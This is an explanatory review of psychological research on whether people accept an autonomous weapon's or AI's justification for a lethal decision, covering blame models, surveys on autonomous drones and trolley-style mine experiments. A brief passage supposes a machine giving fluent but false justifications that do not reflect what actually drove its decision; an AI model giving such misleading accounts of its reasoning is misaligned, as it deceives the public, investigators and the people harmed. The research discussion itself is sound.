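# Whether people can accept a machine's justification for a lethal decision

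## How people explain and justify actions, and why machines are a hard case

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions include the radar-guided guns that warships have carried since the 1970s, which detect and shoot down incoming missiles using criteria the crew sets beforehand. A decision-support system is software that only proposes or ranks targets, and a person decides whether to attack.

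Governments have only recently begun to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts adopted a report describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, examines this wording. In November a UN arms conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia.

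Much of the argument about these weapons concerns whether they can obey the law of war, but they also raise a psychological question. When a pilot kills someone, other people judge the killing partly by the reasons they suppose the pilot had, and they may be unable to do the same for a machine. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz therefore conclude that if people cannot work out a machine's justifications, the machine will have to state them before people can understand and accept its decision.

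*AI in the Sky* (2019) reports three surveys about a dilemma in which a terrorist group in a compound is preparing a suicide bombing. A missile strike would stop the bombing but may kill a child. Calling off the strike would protect the child but leave the bombers free to act. Respondents considered versions in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence agent made the decision.

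In military practice, software may also recommend the strike and leave the pilot to approve it. People can still question the pilot, but part of the pilot's answer will be that the software ranked the compound as a likely bomb factory, and anyone judging the pilot needs to know why it did. The same problem can arise inside autonomous weapons. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, one component may spot a candidate target, another validate it and another attack it, and that these roles may shift with circumstances. It is then unclear which component's workings would explain why the weapon fired.

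### Reasons, and how observers fill them in

People explain accidents by their causes and deliberate acts by the person's reasons. For example, a road sign fell because the wind blew it over. The pilot fired because she believed the bombers were about to set out, wanted to stop them, and gave more weight to the people they meant to kill than to the risk to one child. Her reasons include a belief, a goal and a value, and most everyday explanations of intentional acts contain some mixture of these.

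*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) collects evidence that children explain deliberate acts by reasons from the age of three, and that by four they can tell from those reasons whether an act was good or bad. It adds that adults find it painful not to know why someone acted.

People usually don't state the reasons for their actions, so observers supply them, drawing on the agent's role and situation and on what people in general tend to want. Observers also imagine themselves in the agent's place. In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle list this kind of simulation, empathy, and the inference of mental states among the tools people use to work out why someone broke a norm. Someone who has never flown a drone can still imagine being the pilot at her screen, with the child in view and little time left.

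Malle and colleagues tentatively suggest how picturing a decision might lead people to think it justified. When someone commits a crime under threat to their own life, observers may simulate that person's distress and conflict, sense that they themselves would have made the same choice, and conclude from this that the person acted for good reasons. This conjecture is about coercion, but the argument about machines depends on something very similar being true of pilots.

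An observer has less basis for explaining the drone's actions, because few people have any idea what it would be like to be in the drone's position, or whether there is anything to imagine. But a person could infer a machine's goals without being able to imagine its experience. People do this readily when they say that a chess program moved its knight to threaten the queen.

### From a dead child to a judgment of blame

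Suppose the strike goes ahead and the child dies. Malle and colleagues' Path Model describes, step by step, how an observer gets from that event to judging how much someone is to blame.

The observer first has to notice that something has violated a norm, which is easy and does not require thinking about what was in anyone's mind. The observer then asks whether an agent caused the event. If a gas leak had destroyed the compound, people might feel grief or anger, but they would have nobody to blame. The norm also has to apply to the agent, and the agent has to be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Infants do not meet these conditions, and some observers may think a drone does not either. For those observers, the process stops here.

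If an agent did cause the event, the observer next asks whether it acted intentionally. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Blame is slight if the reasons justify the act and heavy if they do not. Some reasons increase blame, so a pilot who fired out of revenge will get more of it than one who fired to save lives. More serious violations require stronger reasons, and a motive that would justify a lie is not nearly enough to justify a killing.

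In the Path Model, an observer blames an agent for an unintentional event only if they judge that the agent should have prevented it and could have. "Could" covers foresight as well as physical means, since someone who had no way of knowing about a danger could not have averted it. "Should" depends a good deal on role, and people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent harm.

The strike is hard to classify as intentional or unintentional, because the pilot launched the missile on purpose and knew the child might die, but did not want that to happen. Malle and colleagues handle such cases by specifying which event the observer is judging. If it is the launch, the observer considers the pilot's reasons. If it is the child's death, the observer asks whether the pilot should and could have prevented it. She clearly could have, by calling off the strike, so her defence depends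 on her reasons for launching. A pilot who calls off the strike and then watches the bombing happen also needs a justification, because letting people die can also be intentional.

People follow the steps in order by default, but they skip ahead when they already have the information. People who hear of a school shooting, for example, don't ask whether it was deliberate. Earlier research supports separate parts of the model, but the first tests of the whole model came from its proponents' own laboratory. The model ranks cases by blame but doesn't predict how much more blame one case will draw than another.

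Other psychologists doubt that people work through the evidence in this way. In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) proposed that people evaluate a harmful event spontaneously, and that an unfavourable reaction then leads them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, Spellman argues that blame may be an iterative process that runs in both directions and depends on thinking about what would have happened otherwise.

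The disagreement bears on how much a machine can lower blame by giving reasons. If Malle and colleagues are right, a stated reason can lower blame by giving observers information they lack. If Alicke is right, observers who recoil from the idea of a drone killing a child will interpret the drone's stated reason in light of that reaction, and the reason will lower blame less. On Spellman's view, a late justification could still lead people to reconsider what caused the death and what the alternatives were. Malle and colleagues themselves leave open whether emotion is powerful enough to make people skip or distort the steps of judging blame.

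Malle and colleagues think evidence matters mainly because anyone who blames a person has a social duty to give grounds. People may accept "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" sounds unacceptable. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later restatement of the theory, likewise argues that communities set standards of evidence for blame because blame can do harm. This pressure is probably weakest in war, where most people who judge a drone strike are strangers to the pilot and some are her enemies. Malle and colleagues concede that strangers have little motive to gather information before they condemn each other, and Voiklis and Malle note that groups may demand fair blame for their own members but not for outsiders they dislike.

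### Explanation, justification and excuse

An explanation is an account of why an agent acted, whether or not the act was right. For the strike, it might be: "The pilot fired because she believed the bombers were about to set out and wanted to stop them." A justification is an account of why the act was right or permissible, based on the norm or value it served: "The pilot was right to fire, because her duty to protect the people the bomb would have killed outweighed the risk to one child." An excuse is an admission that the act did harm, with a denial that the agent could reasonably have prevented it: "The pilot did not know a child was there, and she had no way to find out."

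The excuse does not fit the case as described, since the pilot knows about the child. A machine can also be excused in a more radical way, by saying "It was only a machine", which denies that the drone is the sort of thing people can blame. Malle and colleagues observe that this defence can avert blame completely when people believe it, but that it marks the agent as morally ineligible. People can still blame those who built and launched the drone.

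The same sentence can both explain and justify an action, so people confuse the two. Malle and colleagues treat justifications as a subset of reasons: the beliefs and desires that a community finds acceptable. Even a false belief can justify an action if it was sensible to hold. Some evidence suggests that beliefs reduce blame more than desires do, so "I thought the bomb was in that building" may reduce a pilot's blame more than "I wanted to save people". But many explanations justify nothing. If a drone reported that the compound matched a stored pattern with 94 per cent confidence, that could accurately explain why it fired, but it wouldn't justify the strike because it mentions no norm.

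Some of the norms that a justification for a strike can cite come from the law of war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack if the target proves to be civilian or the likely harm to civilians proves excessive.

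A legal justification for the strike would therefore have to claim that the compound was a military target, that the danger to the child was not excessive given the bombing the strike would prevent, and that whoever launched the missile had looked for a safer way. Lawyers dispute how far a machine could make these assessments, but the three rules require a justification to contain much more than a confidence score.

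### What it is to accept a decision, and who has to

Malle and Scheutz write in summarising their argument that people should be able to "understand and accept" a machine's decisions, but they do not define "accept" there. It could mean at least four things: judging the decision right, blaming the agent less, trusting the agent (being ready to rely on it next time), or consenting to its use, as a voter might consent to an army's having such drones.

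A person can accept a decision in one of these senses and reject it in another. Scheutz and Malle, in an earlier paper also titled *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, cite the philosopher Williston for the view that someone in a moral dilemma may do the wrong thing and still not deserve blame. An observer who takes that view of the pilot blames her less but still thinks her decision was wrong. A colonel may trust a drone to hit its target and still oppose sending it out alone. An experiment that measures blame therefore does not test consent, and one that measures trust may not test any of the other senses.

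People can accept a justification in any of the four senses and still be wrong to do so. A fluent but false justification might lead them to approve the strike, forgive the drone, rely on it and vote for more drones. Acceptance is warranted only if the reasons the machine states are the ones that produced its decision and are good enough to justify killing someone. Surveys can measure whether a statement persuades people without anyone checking whether it is true.

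The audience also matters. An operator or commander hears the machine's reasons before the strike and may have only seconds to decide whether to let it go ahead. The most useful statement for that person is one that exposes a mistake, such as the drone taking a school bus for a lorry. An investigator comes afterwards, with time and access to records, and needs to know what really drove the decision, including anything discreditable. A well-phrased explanation should be less likely to satisfy the investigator than the operator.

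The public learns of the strike from the news and decides, loosely and over years, whether its government may use such weapons. Malle and Scheutz mean this audience when they call ordinary people the likely arbiters of machines' life-and-death decisions. Another audience is the people harmed, here the child's family. Malle and colleagues say that repairing a relationship after a wrong takes some mix of admission, acceptable justification, sincere remorse, apology and sometimes restitution. A drone could be built to state a justification, but it is much less clear who would offer the family the rest, and a reason that satisfies a distant newspaper reader might insult them. Surveys of the general public cannot show what this family, or an investigator, would accept.

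### The 2021 claim, link by link

Malle and Scheutz begin from the observation that many people are inclined to judge machines morally at all. For those people, the argument has four links:

1. People apply the same norms to machines as to humans. Asked what the drone should do about the compound, they give the same answers as for the pilot.
2. People judge the decisions that machines actually make differently from the same decisions by humans.
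3. They do so because they grant the human justifications, by imagining the human's experience of the situation, and cannot do this for the machine.
4. People would be readier to accept the machine's decisions if it stated its justifications.

Researchers can test each of these separately. They can ask respondents what an agent facing the decision should do, and compare the answers for the pilot and the drone. They can tell respondents what the agent did, and compare how much blame the pilot and the drone receive. They can ask respondents to explain why they assigned that blame, and check whether they mention the pilot's predicament more often than the drone's. They can also give only some respondents a statement of the machine's reasons, and test whether it changes acceptance in one of the four senses.

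People can hold a pilot and a drone to the same norms and still blame them differently for the same choice, because the two judgments depend on different information. A norm judgment is about what an agent should or may do. Voiklis and Malle argue that people judge whether an act is permissible largely by comparing that type of action with a set of norms, and that the agent's particular mental states matter less. A blame judgment is about how much the agent is at fault, and it also depends on those mental states. If observers have trouble reading the machine's reasons, then, the trouble should mainly affect blame. *AI in the Sky* found shared norms and differing blame, which fits this explanation, though such a pattern can have other causes.

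The third link is the hardest to establish. Malle and Scheutz present it as the best explanation of the difference, but *AI in the Sky*, which they also co-wrote, offers another. It attributes the difference to people's assumptions about social structure: respondents less readily saw machines as part of one, and so justified their actions differently. A pilot works within a chain of command, so an observer may assume, without imagining her experience, that somebody authorised her to fire. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If observers lack a sense of how the decision looked from the inside, the drone's account of how it weighed the child against the bombing might provide it. If they do not assume that the strike was authorised, it would be more useful to tell them that a named commander approved it under stated rules, and it might not matter whether the drone or the commander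 told them.

Malle and Scheutz argue that if people fail to infer a machine's justifications, the machine will have to communicate them. That makes stating the justification necessary for acceptance, but it may not be enough. Observers might disbelieve it, or believe it and dislike the reasons, since on the Path Model bad reasons raise blame just as good ones lower it. If a drone reports that it counted a child as 0.3 expected deaths, some people will blame it more than if it had reported nothing.

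## What people assume about a machine before it gives any reasons

Malle and Scheutz's argument depends on what people assume about a machine that has given no reasons. If they are right that observers cannot imagine a drone's reasons the way they can imagine a pilot's, people should have trouble saying why a drone fired, and this trouble should partly explain their reluctance to let it decide. Psychologists have studied both predictions, mostly outside war.

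### What people infer about a robot's reasons

People explain robots in much the same terms they use for each other. In 2019, Malle and the robotics researcher Maartje de Graaf analysed people's verbal explanations to find out which mental states people were attributing, according to Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025). *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, cites this work as evidence that people explain robots this way spontaneously. So someone who hears that a drone fired on the compound can probably say easily that it thought the bombers were inside and wanted to stop them.

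People who talk this way may not believe that the drone has a mind, any more than someone who says the car doesn't want to start. Datteri points out that few experiments on human-robot interaction were explicitly designed to study whether people believe robots have minds.

Some people assume that a robot forms beliefs about what others are thinking, though robots arguably do not. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looked the other way. Nineteen per cent said the robot behaved as it did because it believed the person was deceiving it. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot when negotiating with it over resources.

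According to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the explanations people expect of robots mostly mention what the robot perceived, wanted and thought. Very few mention what it felt or chose, and only two explicitly mention something else it could have done.

A justification for the strike would have to explain why the pilot fired when she could have held back. The evidence is weak, because people often leave out the rejected alternative when they explain each other's actions too. Still, it narrows the third link in Malle and Scheutz's argument. People can credit a drone with beliefs and goals, but they may not picture it weighing one life against another.

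### Overconfidence about humans

Judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reach their decisions, yet three experiments in *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from them than from algorithms doing the same work. The paper proposes that this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans make decisions.

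To test this, they borrowed a method from earlier psychological research on how well people understand mechanical devices. People rate how well they understand something, write a detailed explanation of how it works, and then rate their understanding again. Someone who only feels that they understand it will run into parts they can't explain and so has reason to lower their rating, while someone who really understands it does not.

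Bonezzi and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, each with about 400 people online. The experiments covered assessing the risk that a prisoner would reoffend, screening recorded job interviews, and diagnosing arthritis from a scan. In each, the researchers randomly assigned people to read about a human or an algorithm making the decision. Half the people rated their understanding of the process straight away, from 1 to 7. The other half first explained the process, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know a step. The average ratings were as follows.

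| Decision | Human, before explaining | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Job interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had not yet tried to explain anything rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among people who had tried, the difference was only 0.19. The difference fell from 1.52 to 0.33 for the radiologist and from 1.77 to 0.80 for the recruiter, where a little under half of it remained.

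People do have trouble understanding machines. Their final ratings of how well they understood the algorithms were about 3 out of 7 or lower, but their ratings for the humans were not much higher. Most of the original difference arose because people had overestimated how well they understood humans.

One weakness in applying this method to the pilot is that it relies on people describing a process, and they can know why someone acted without being able to do that. Someone may have no idea how a judge estimates risk and still be right that she released a prisoner because he showed remorse. The ratings also measure only how well people felt they understood, so they cannot show whether anyone's account of the judge was more accurate than their account of the algorithm.

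The false confidence seems to come partly from projection, or using one's own thinking as a guide to someone else's. In a further experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues told one group that the risk of reoffending is easy to judge and that ordinary people are good at it. They told a second group that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group felt they better understood how they would judge the risk themselves, and they also overrated their understanding of the judge by more. Their rating of that understanding fell by 1.38 points once they had to explain, compared with 0.48 in the second group. What people had read made no reliable difference to how much they overrated their understanding of the algorithm.

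The researchers also asked some people to write about how they differed from a radiologist. The drop after explaining was 0.36 points among these people, compared with 1.06 among those who had not done the exercise. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm again had no reliable effect.

This is close to the mechanism Malle and Scheutz propose, since people use themselves as a model for the human much more than for the machine. But the experiments also suggest that people can feel they have understood someone when they haven't. Most people have never flown a military drone, and if they thought about how different a pilot's training and work are from their own, they might become less sure of her reasons. The experiments didn't test this prediction, because nobody in them judged a killing.

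Projection may also make people trust the human less. Bonezzi and colleagues note that people may project their own biases onto a recruiter and therefore trust the algorithm more. Similarly, an observer who would have wanted revenge on the bombers might suspect that the pilot did too.

In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report the same illusion in medicine. Across experiments with 2,699 people, participants believed they understood doctors' decisions better than they did. The researchers attribute resistance to medical AI both to this illusion and to the difficulty of understanding algorithms.

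*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that people who believed they could look up an explanation of an algorithm felt that they understood the algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. This illusion of understanding could then lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. An army might therefore win some public confidence just by announcing that its drones provide explanations for their decisions, even if the explanations were useless.

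### Objections to a machine deciding at all

Someone might understand a machine's decision and still object that a machine made it. Bigman and Gray tested for this in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), using online samples from the United States and Canada. In most of their studies, they asked whether it was appropriate for a particular person or machine to make a decision, whether that person or machine should be the one to make it, and whether it should be forbidden from making it. The combined score, from 1 to 5, is closer to a measure of consent than of the other senses of acceptance, and it does not measure blame.

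In the military case, a drone flying over Baghdad detects a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or an autonomous computer system called CompNet decides to fire, despite the risk to bystanders. The strike fails to kill the man and kills four children on their way to school. People gave the colonel an average rating of 2.97 and CompNet an average of 1.69.

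The scenario described CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the colonel as having plenty of it, which could have influenced the answers. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the study without those descriptions. The gap narrowed only a little, with the colonel at 2.77 and CompNet at 1.65.

They also tested whether people object only when things go wrong. In another version, some people read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. Success raised the ratings overall, but people still strongly preferred the human, rating the colonel 3.53 and CompNet 1.90 on average across good and bad outcomes. The preference was smaller in a medical case where surgery saved a child from paralysis. People rated the doctor 3.43 and the computer 2.71 in that case.

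But one success is weak evidence of a machine's reliability. Someone who reads that CompNet's missile killed the right man may think that was luck. The objection evidently doesn't depend on the machine having done harm, but it could still depend on people expecting harm next time.

Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to how much mind people see in the decision-maker. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the first military study, people rated CompNet's agency at 2.63 out of 5 and the colonel's at 3.62. They rated CompNet's experience at 1.16 and the colonel's at 3.28. Once the researchers adjusted for both ratings, the difference in permissibility between human and machine was no longer statistically significant.

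This analysis has two weaknesses. Almost everyone gave the computer close to the lowest possible score for experience, so the score mostly indicates whether someone had read about a computer or a colonel. People in the military studies also rated the mind after judging permissibility, and that judgment may have affected the rating.

A separate experiment is more convincing because the decision-maker was always human. Bigman and Gray described Colonel Jones to 485 people as having high or low agency (the ability to think) and high or low experience (the ability to feel). Low agency reduced his permissibility score from 3.27 to 2.71, and low experience reduced it from 3.24 to 2.76. So people seem to want someone who can both think and feel to make such decisions. But each deficit lowered the colonel's score by only about half a point, whereas CompNet scored more than a point and a half below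 him in the study with good and bad outcomes. People may have other objections to the machine, or they may think it has far less ability to think and feel than even a colonel who is low in either.

Bigman and Gray then tried three ways of making machines more acceptable, all of them using the surgery case:

- **Limiting the machine to advice.** Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice and 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone. Only 4 wanted the computer to decide.
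- **Making the machine seem to feel.** Some people heard the computer speak in an expressive voice and describe itself as able to feel emotions. Others heard a flat voice say that it had none. The expressive version scored higher for experience but not reliably higher for permissibility (2.43 against 2.29). The researchers suspect that some people found it eerie.
- **Making the machine more expert.** When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. But when each person judged only the doctor or only the computer, a higher success rate made no reliable difference.

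Bigman and Gray describe the results on advice and feelings as relatively inconclusive. The preference for an advised doctor suggests that people might accept decision-support systems more readily than autonomous weapons. However, participants may have been picturing a doctor who thinks hard about the advice, whereas a hurried officer might simply follow it.

People's objections also depend on what they think the machine is deciding. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on AI that upholds moral rules people have already set. Participants evaluated AI more favourably than humans in this role because they suspected the humans, but not the AI, of ulterior motives.

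These studies concerned consumers and businesses. A weapon that refuses to fire on a listed hospital is also applying a settled rule, and people might welcome that. But a drone has to do much more than apply a rule when it judges whether the risk to a child is excessive.

### Attitudes to autonomous weapons

Surveys that ask directly about autonomous weapons usually find that most people oppose them. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, cite a 2013 survey in which about 55 per cent of American adults were opposed, and Ipsos polling across many countries in which about 61 per cent were. Of the opponents in the Ipsos polling, 66 per cent thought that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line, 53 per cent thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent worried about malfunctions. But such polls often give no context, and people who dislike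 war in general may oppose any weapon a pollster asks about.

In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 American adults to choose between two drones for an imagined UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose human pilot chooses the target or an autonomous drone that chooses it without further human input. Among people told nothing about the drones' accuracy, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous one.

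Other groups also read about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about double those in the group with no information, though this result did not hold in all of the researchers' checks. When the piloted drone was modestly riskier, the odds were about ten times those in the equal-risk group. Starting from 7 per cent in the group with no information, these ratios imply support of about 13 per cent when the risks were equal and roughly 60 per cent when the piloted drone was modestly riskier. Support did not reliably rise further when the piloted drone was much riskier, so a substantial minority seem to have wanted a human pilot even then.

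People tend to prefer piloted drones to autonomous ones partly because they expect autonomous drones to make more mistakes. Rosendorf and colleagues asked a separate sample of 300 Americans to guess the risk that each type of drone would misidentify its target. The average guess was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. People who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so fear of mistakes cannot be the only reason.

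The jump to roughly 60 per cent may also depend on seeing both options side by side. In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiments, the computer's success rate mattered a great deal when people chose between the computer and the doctor, but hardly at all when they judged one of them alone. A commander choosing a weapon makes this kind of comparison, while someone reading about a single drone strike in a newspaper usually doesn't.

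Rosendorf and colleagues also tested whether accountability would increase support for the autonomous drone. They told one group that military officers had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would have to answer for any unlawful killing. This did not reliably increase support. Yet in a further survey of 1,037 Americans, most thought it would be harder to assign legal and moral responsibility for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous.

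This counts somewhat against the idea that people mainly need to hear that somebody authorised the machine, one remedy the explanation in *AI in the Sky* would suggest. But these people were choosing which drone to send, and authorisation may matter more to someone deciding how much blame a strike deserves.

Concern for dignity added little to the explanation of which drone people preferred. A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the participants how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and that an autonomous execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Participants who agreed more strongly were more likely to prefer the piloted drone, but the link was not reliable in the groups where the autonomous drone made fewer mistakes. The link is also partly circular,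 because anyone who thinks that only humans should kill humans has more or less rejected autonomous weapons already.

In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity, although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. In the main experiment, nobody used the word "dignity" when giving reasons for their choice, though one person wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". These Americans rarely objected in terms of dignity, but the philosophical argument from dignity does not depend on how many people share it.

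Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, found that staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence thought a human-operated drone showed more respect for human dignity than an autonomous weapon. The 239 military and civilian staff each read about one of the two weapons, which did the same thing with the same result. They also trusted and supported the drone more, and felt less anxious about it. The American results may differ partly because the Americans compared two weapons instead of judging one.

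The Dutch staff nevertheless considered the actions of the human-operated and autonomous weapons equally fair. They seem to have accepted the autonomous weapon in this sense, though they were less willing to trust it or support its use.

In Verdiesen's study, military personnel attributed more agency, including thought and free will, to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone. Verdiesen had expected them to see the autonomous weapon as a tool without mental states. She warns that the sample was small and that the groups were uneven, possibly because some people dropped out when they found their questions were about an ordinary drone.

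None of the studies of military decisions varied the explanation for a strike, and none gave participants a machine's reasons for firing. Bigman and Gray changed the outcome and the description of the decision-maker, Rosendorf and colleagues changed the risk of error and the accountability of officers, and Verdiesen changed who controlled the weapon and how much agency the description attributed to it. The studies therefore show what an explanation would have to overcome, but give only indirect evidence on whether it would succeed.

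### Which objections an explanation could meet

An explanation is most likely to satisfy people who object that they cannot tell what the machine was doing. The drone could report what it had detected, how it had assessed the danger to the child, and why it fired instead of waiting. This report would describe the drone's choice, which people tend to leave out when they imagine a robot's reasons.

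But if people distrust the drone because they think they understand the pilot, asking them to write out how she made her decision is another way to narrow the gap. Aiming only for a drone that feels as easy to understand as a pilot would be a mistake, because people could become overconfident that they understand both.

People who expect the machine to make mistakes need to know how often it has been wrong before, and how often human pilots have. If they think an autonomous drone picks the wrong target half the time, a clear explanation of one strike shouldn't reassure them, because the drone could still be wrong about who was in the building. An army could publish these error rates without building a drone that explains itself.

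Some people object that a machine cannot think or feel. A machine that gives good reasons might persuade them that it can think, and the experiment that varied the descriptions of colonels suggests that this could make its decisions somewhat more acceptable. Its reasons would do much less to show that it can feel, and claiming to have emotions did not reliably make the computer more acceptable.

An explanation is least likely to persuade people who believe that only a human should decide to kill, or who refuse to accept that a machine can be morally judged, because more information about the drone's reasons wouldn't address their objection. Giving a human the final decision might satisfy them, but they would then expect that human to justify it.

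## Experiments in which a human and a machine make the same lethal decision

To test whether people judge a machine's lethal decision differently from a person's, psychologists write one story, change only who makes the decision, and randomly assign participants to read one version. If the groups answer differently, the most likely reason is who made the decision.

Most of the experiments behind Malle and Scheutz's argument also pause the story at the moment of decision to ask readers for a norm judgment. Readers then learn what the agent did and judge how much blame it deserves. Some read that the agent acted and others that it held back, so the researchers can compare a human and a machine that made the same choice. The difference in blame between the human and the machine can be large for one choice and absent for the other.

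### A runaway train in a coal mine

Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues built much of this research on a story set in a coal mine. A repairman, or a repair robot, is inspecting the rail controls and sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes. They will die if it hits the wall ahead. The agent can switch the train onto a side rail, which would save the four but kill a miner working there with a headset on.

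This is a version of the trolley problem, which philosophers use to ask whether it is right to kill one person to save several. The robot carries no weapon, but its choice resembles the drone's at the compound because it must either kill someone or let others die.

In the first study, published in 2015, people blamed the repairman far more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but the difference was smaller for the robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, according to an early draft by Malle and Scheutz, the man got 60 points of blame for switching the train and killing one miner, and 12 for doing nothing and letting four die. The robot got less blame than the man for switching (40) and more for doing nothing (29). Likewise, switching seemed wrong to 49 per cent of those who read about the man and 13 per cent of those who read about the robot, while doing nothing seemed wrong to 15 and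 30 per cent.

There was little evidence that people also held the robot to a different norm, although the researchers first thought that people expected it more strongly than the man to sacrifice the one miner. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the data in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and found that 73.5 per cent of people had called the switch permissible for the robot and 65.4 per cent for the man. Chance could easily produce that difference among 127 people, and no difference in norms appeared in later unpublished repetitions.

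The difference in blame has held up better, though it has shrunk. Malle and Scheutz found it in three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*. Komatsu and colleagues report that a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans produced an average effect size of 0.25. An effect size compares a difference with the spread of people's answers, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Across that series, people blamed humans and robots differently only for doing nothing. The robot's 20-point advantage for switching the train in 2015 did not replicate.

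### The mine story in Japan and the United States

If the asymmetry comes from a general difficulty in imagining a robot's position, it should appear in countries with quite different attitudes to robots. Komatsu and colleagues therefore tested the mine story in Japan, where they expected people to be more willing to treat a robot as a moral agent.

Their first experiment gave 503 Japanese participants a translation of the original story. Their second ran in Japan and the United States at the same time and used a different version. In it, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute and dropping coal onto the track, but a miner working there would fall through with the coal and die. The analysis covered 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans. The average blame ratings were as follows.

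| Study | Human acts | Robot acts | Human does not act | Robot does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 mine study, United States | 60 | 40 | 12 | 29 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and United States | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In the second experiment, people blamed the robot 9.4 points more than the human for not acting and letting the four miners die (23.7 versus 14.3), but only 1.2 points more for acting (42.4 versus 41.2). The gap for not acting had an effect size of 0.36, and the difference between the two gaps had an effect size of only 0.15.

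People blamed the robot nearly twice as much for killing one miner as for letting four die, but they forgave it less than they forgave a human for letting the four die.

The pattern did not differ reliably between the countries, but the American sample was about 40 per cent smaller, and its results alone were too weak to rule out chance. The gap was much larger, at just under 17 points in both countries, among people who had said that the agent was permitted to open the chute and then read that it did not. Komatsu and colleagues assume that these people saw holding back as breaking a norm, but someone can think that a repairman is permitted to open the chute without thinking that he is obliged to.

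Americans were about equally likely to call opening the chute permissible for the robot (54.8 per cent) and for the human (56.8 per cent). Japanese students called it permissible more often for the robot (50.6 per cent) than for the human (39.7 per cent). So the first premise of Malle and Scheutz's argument, that people apply the same norms to humans and machines, held for these Americans but not for the Japanese.

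Komatsu and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect something special about humans rather than robots. People understand why a man would shrink from killing a fellow miner, so they blame him less, but they do not make the same allowance for the robot. This is the simplest form of the imagination account. The researchers asked participants to explain their ratings and used the answers to identify those who refused to treat the robot as a moral agent, but did not report how many participants mentioned how hard the man's choice was.

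### A missile strike on a compound

The surveys in *AI in the Sky* moved the dilemma to war. An earlier conference version describes three studies whose story follows the film *Eye in the Sky*. In every version of the story, military and legal commanders had approved a missile strike, and the agent then launched or cancelled it.

The first study had 720 online participants, who read about a human pilot, an autonomous drone or a disembodied AI. Only 22 per cent called the decision they read about morally wrong. More participants thought it wrong for the pilot to cancel (26 per cent) than to launch (15 per cent), but for the two machines, more thought it wrong to launch (28 per cent) than to cancel (20 per cent).

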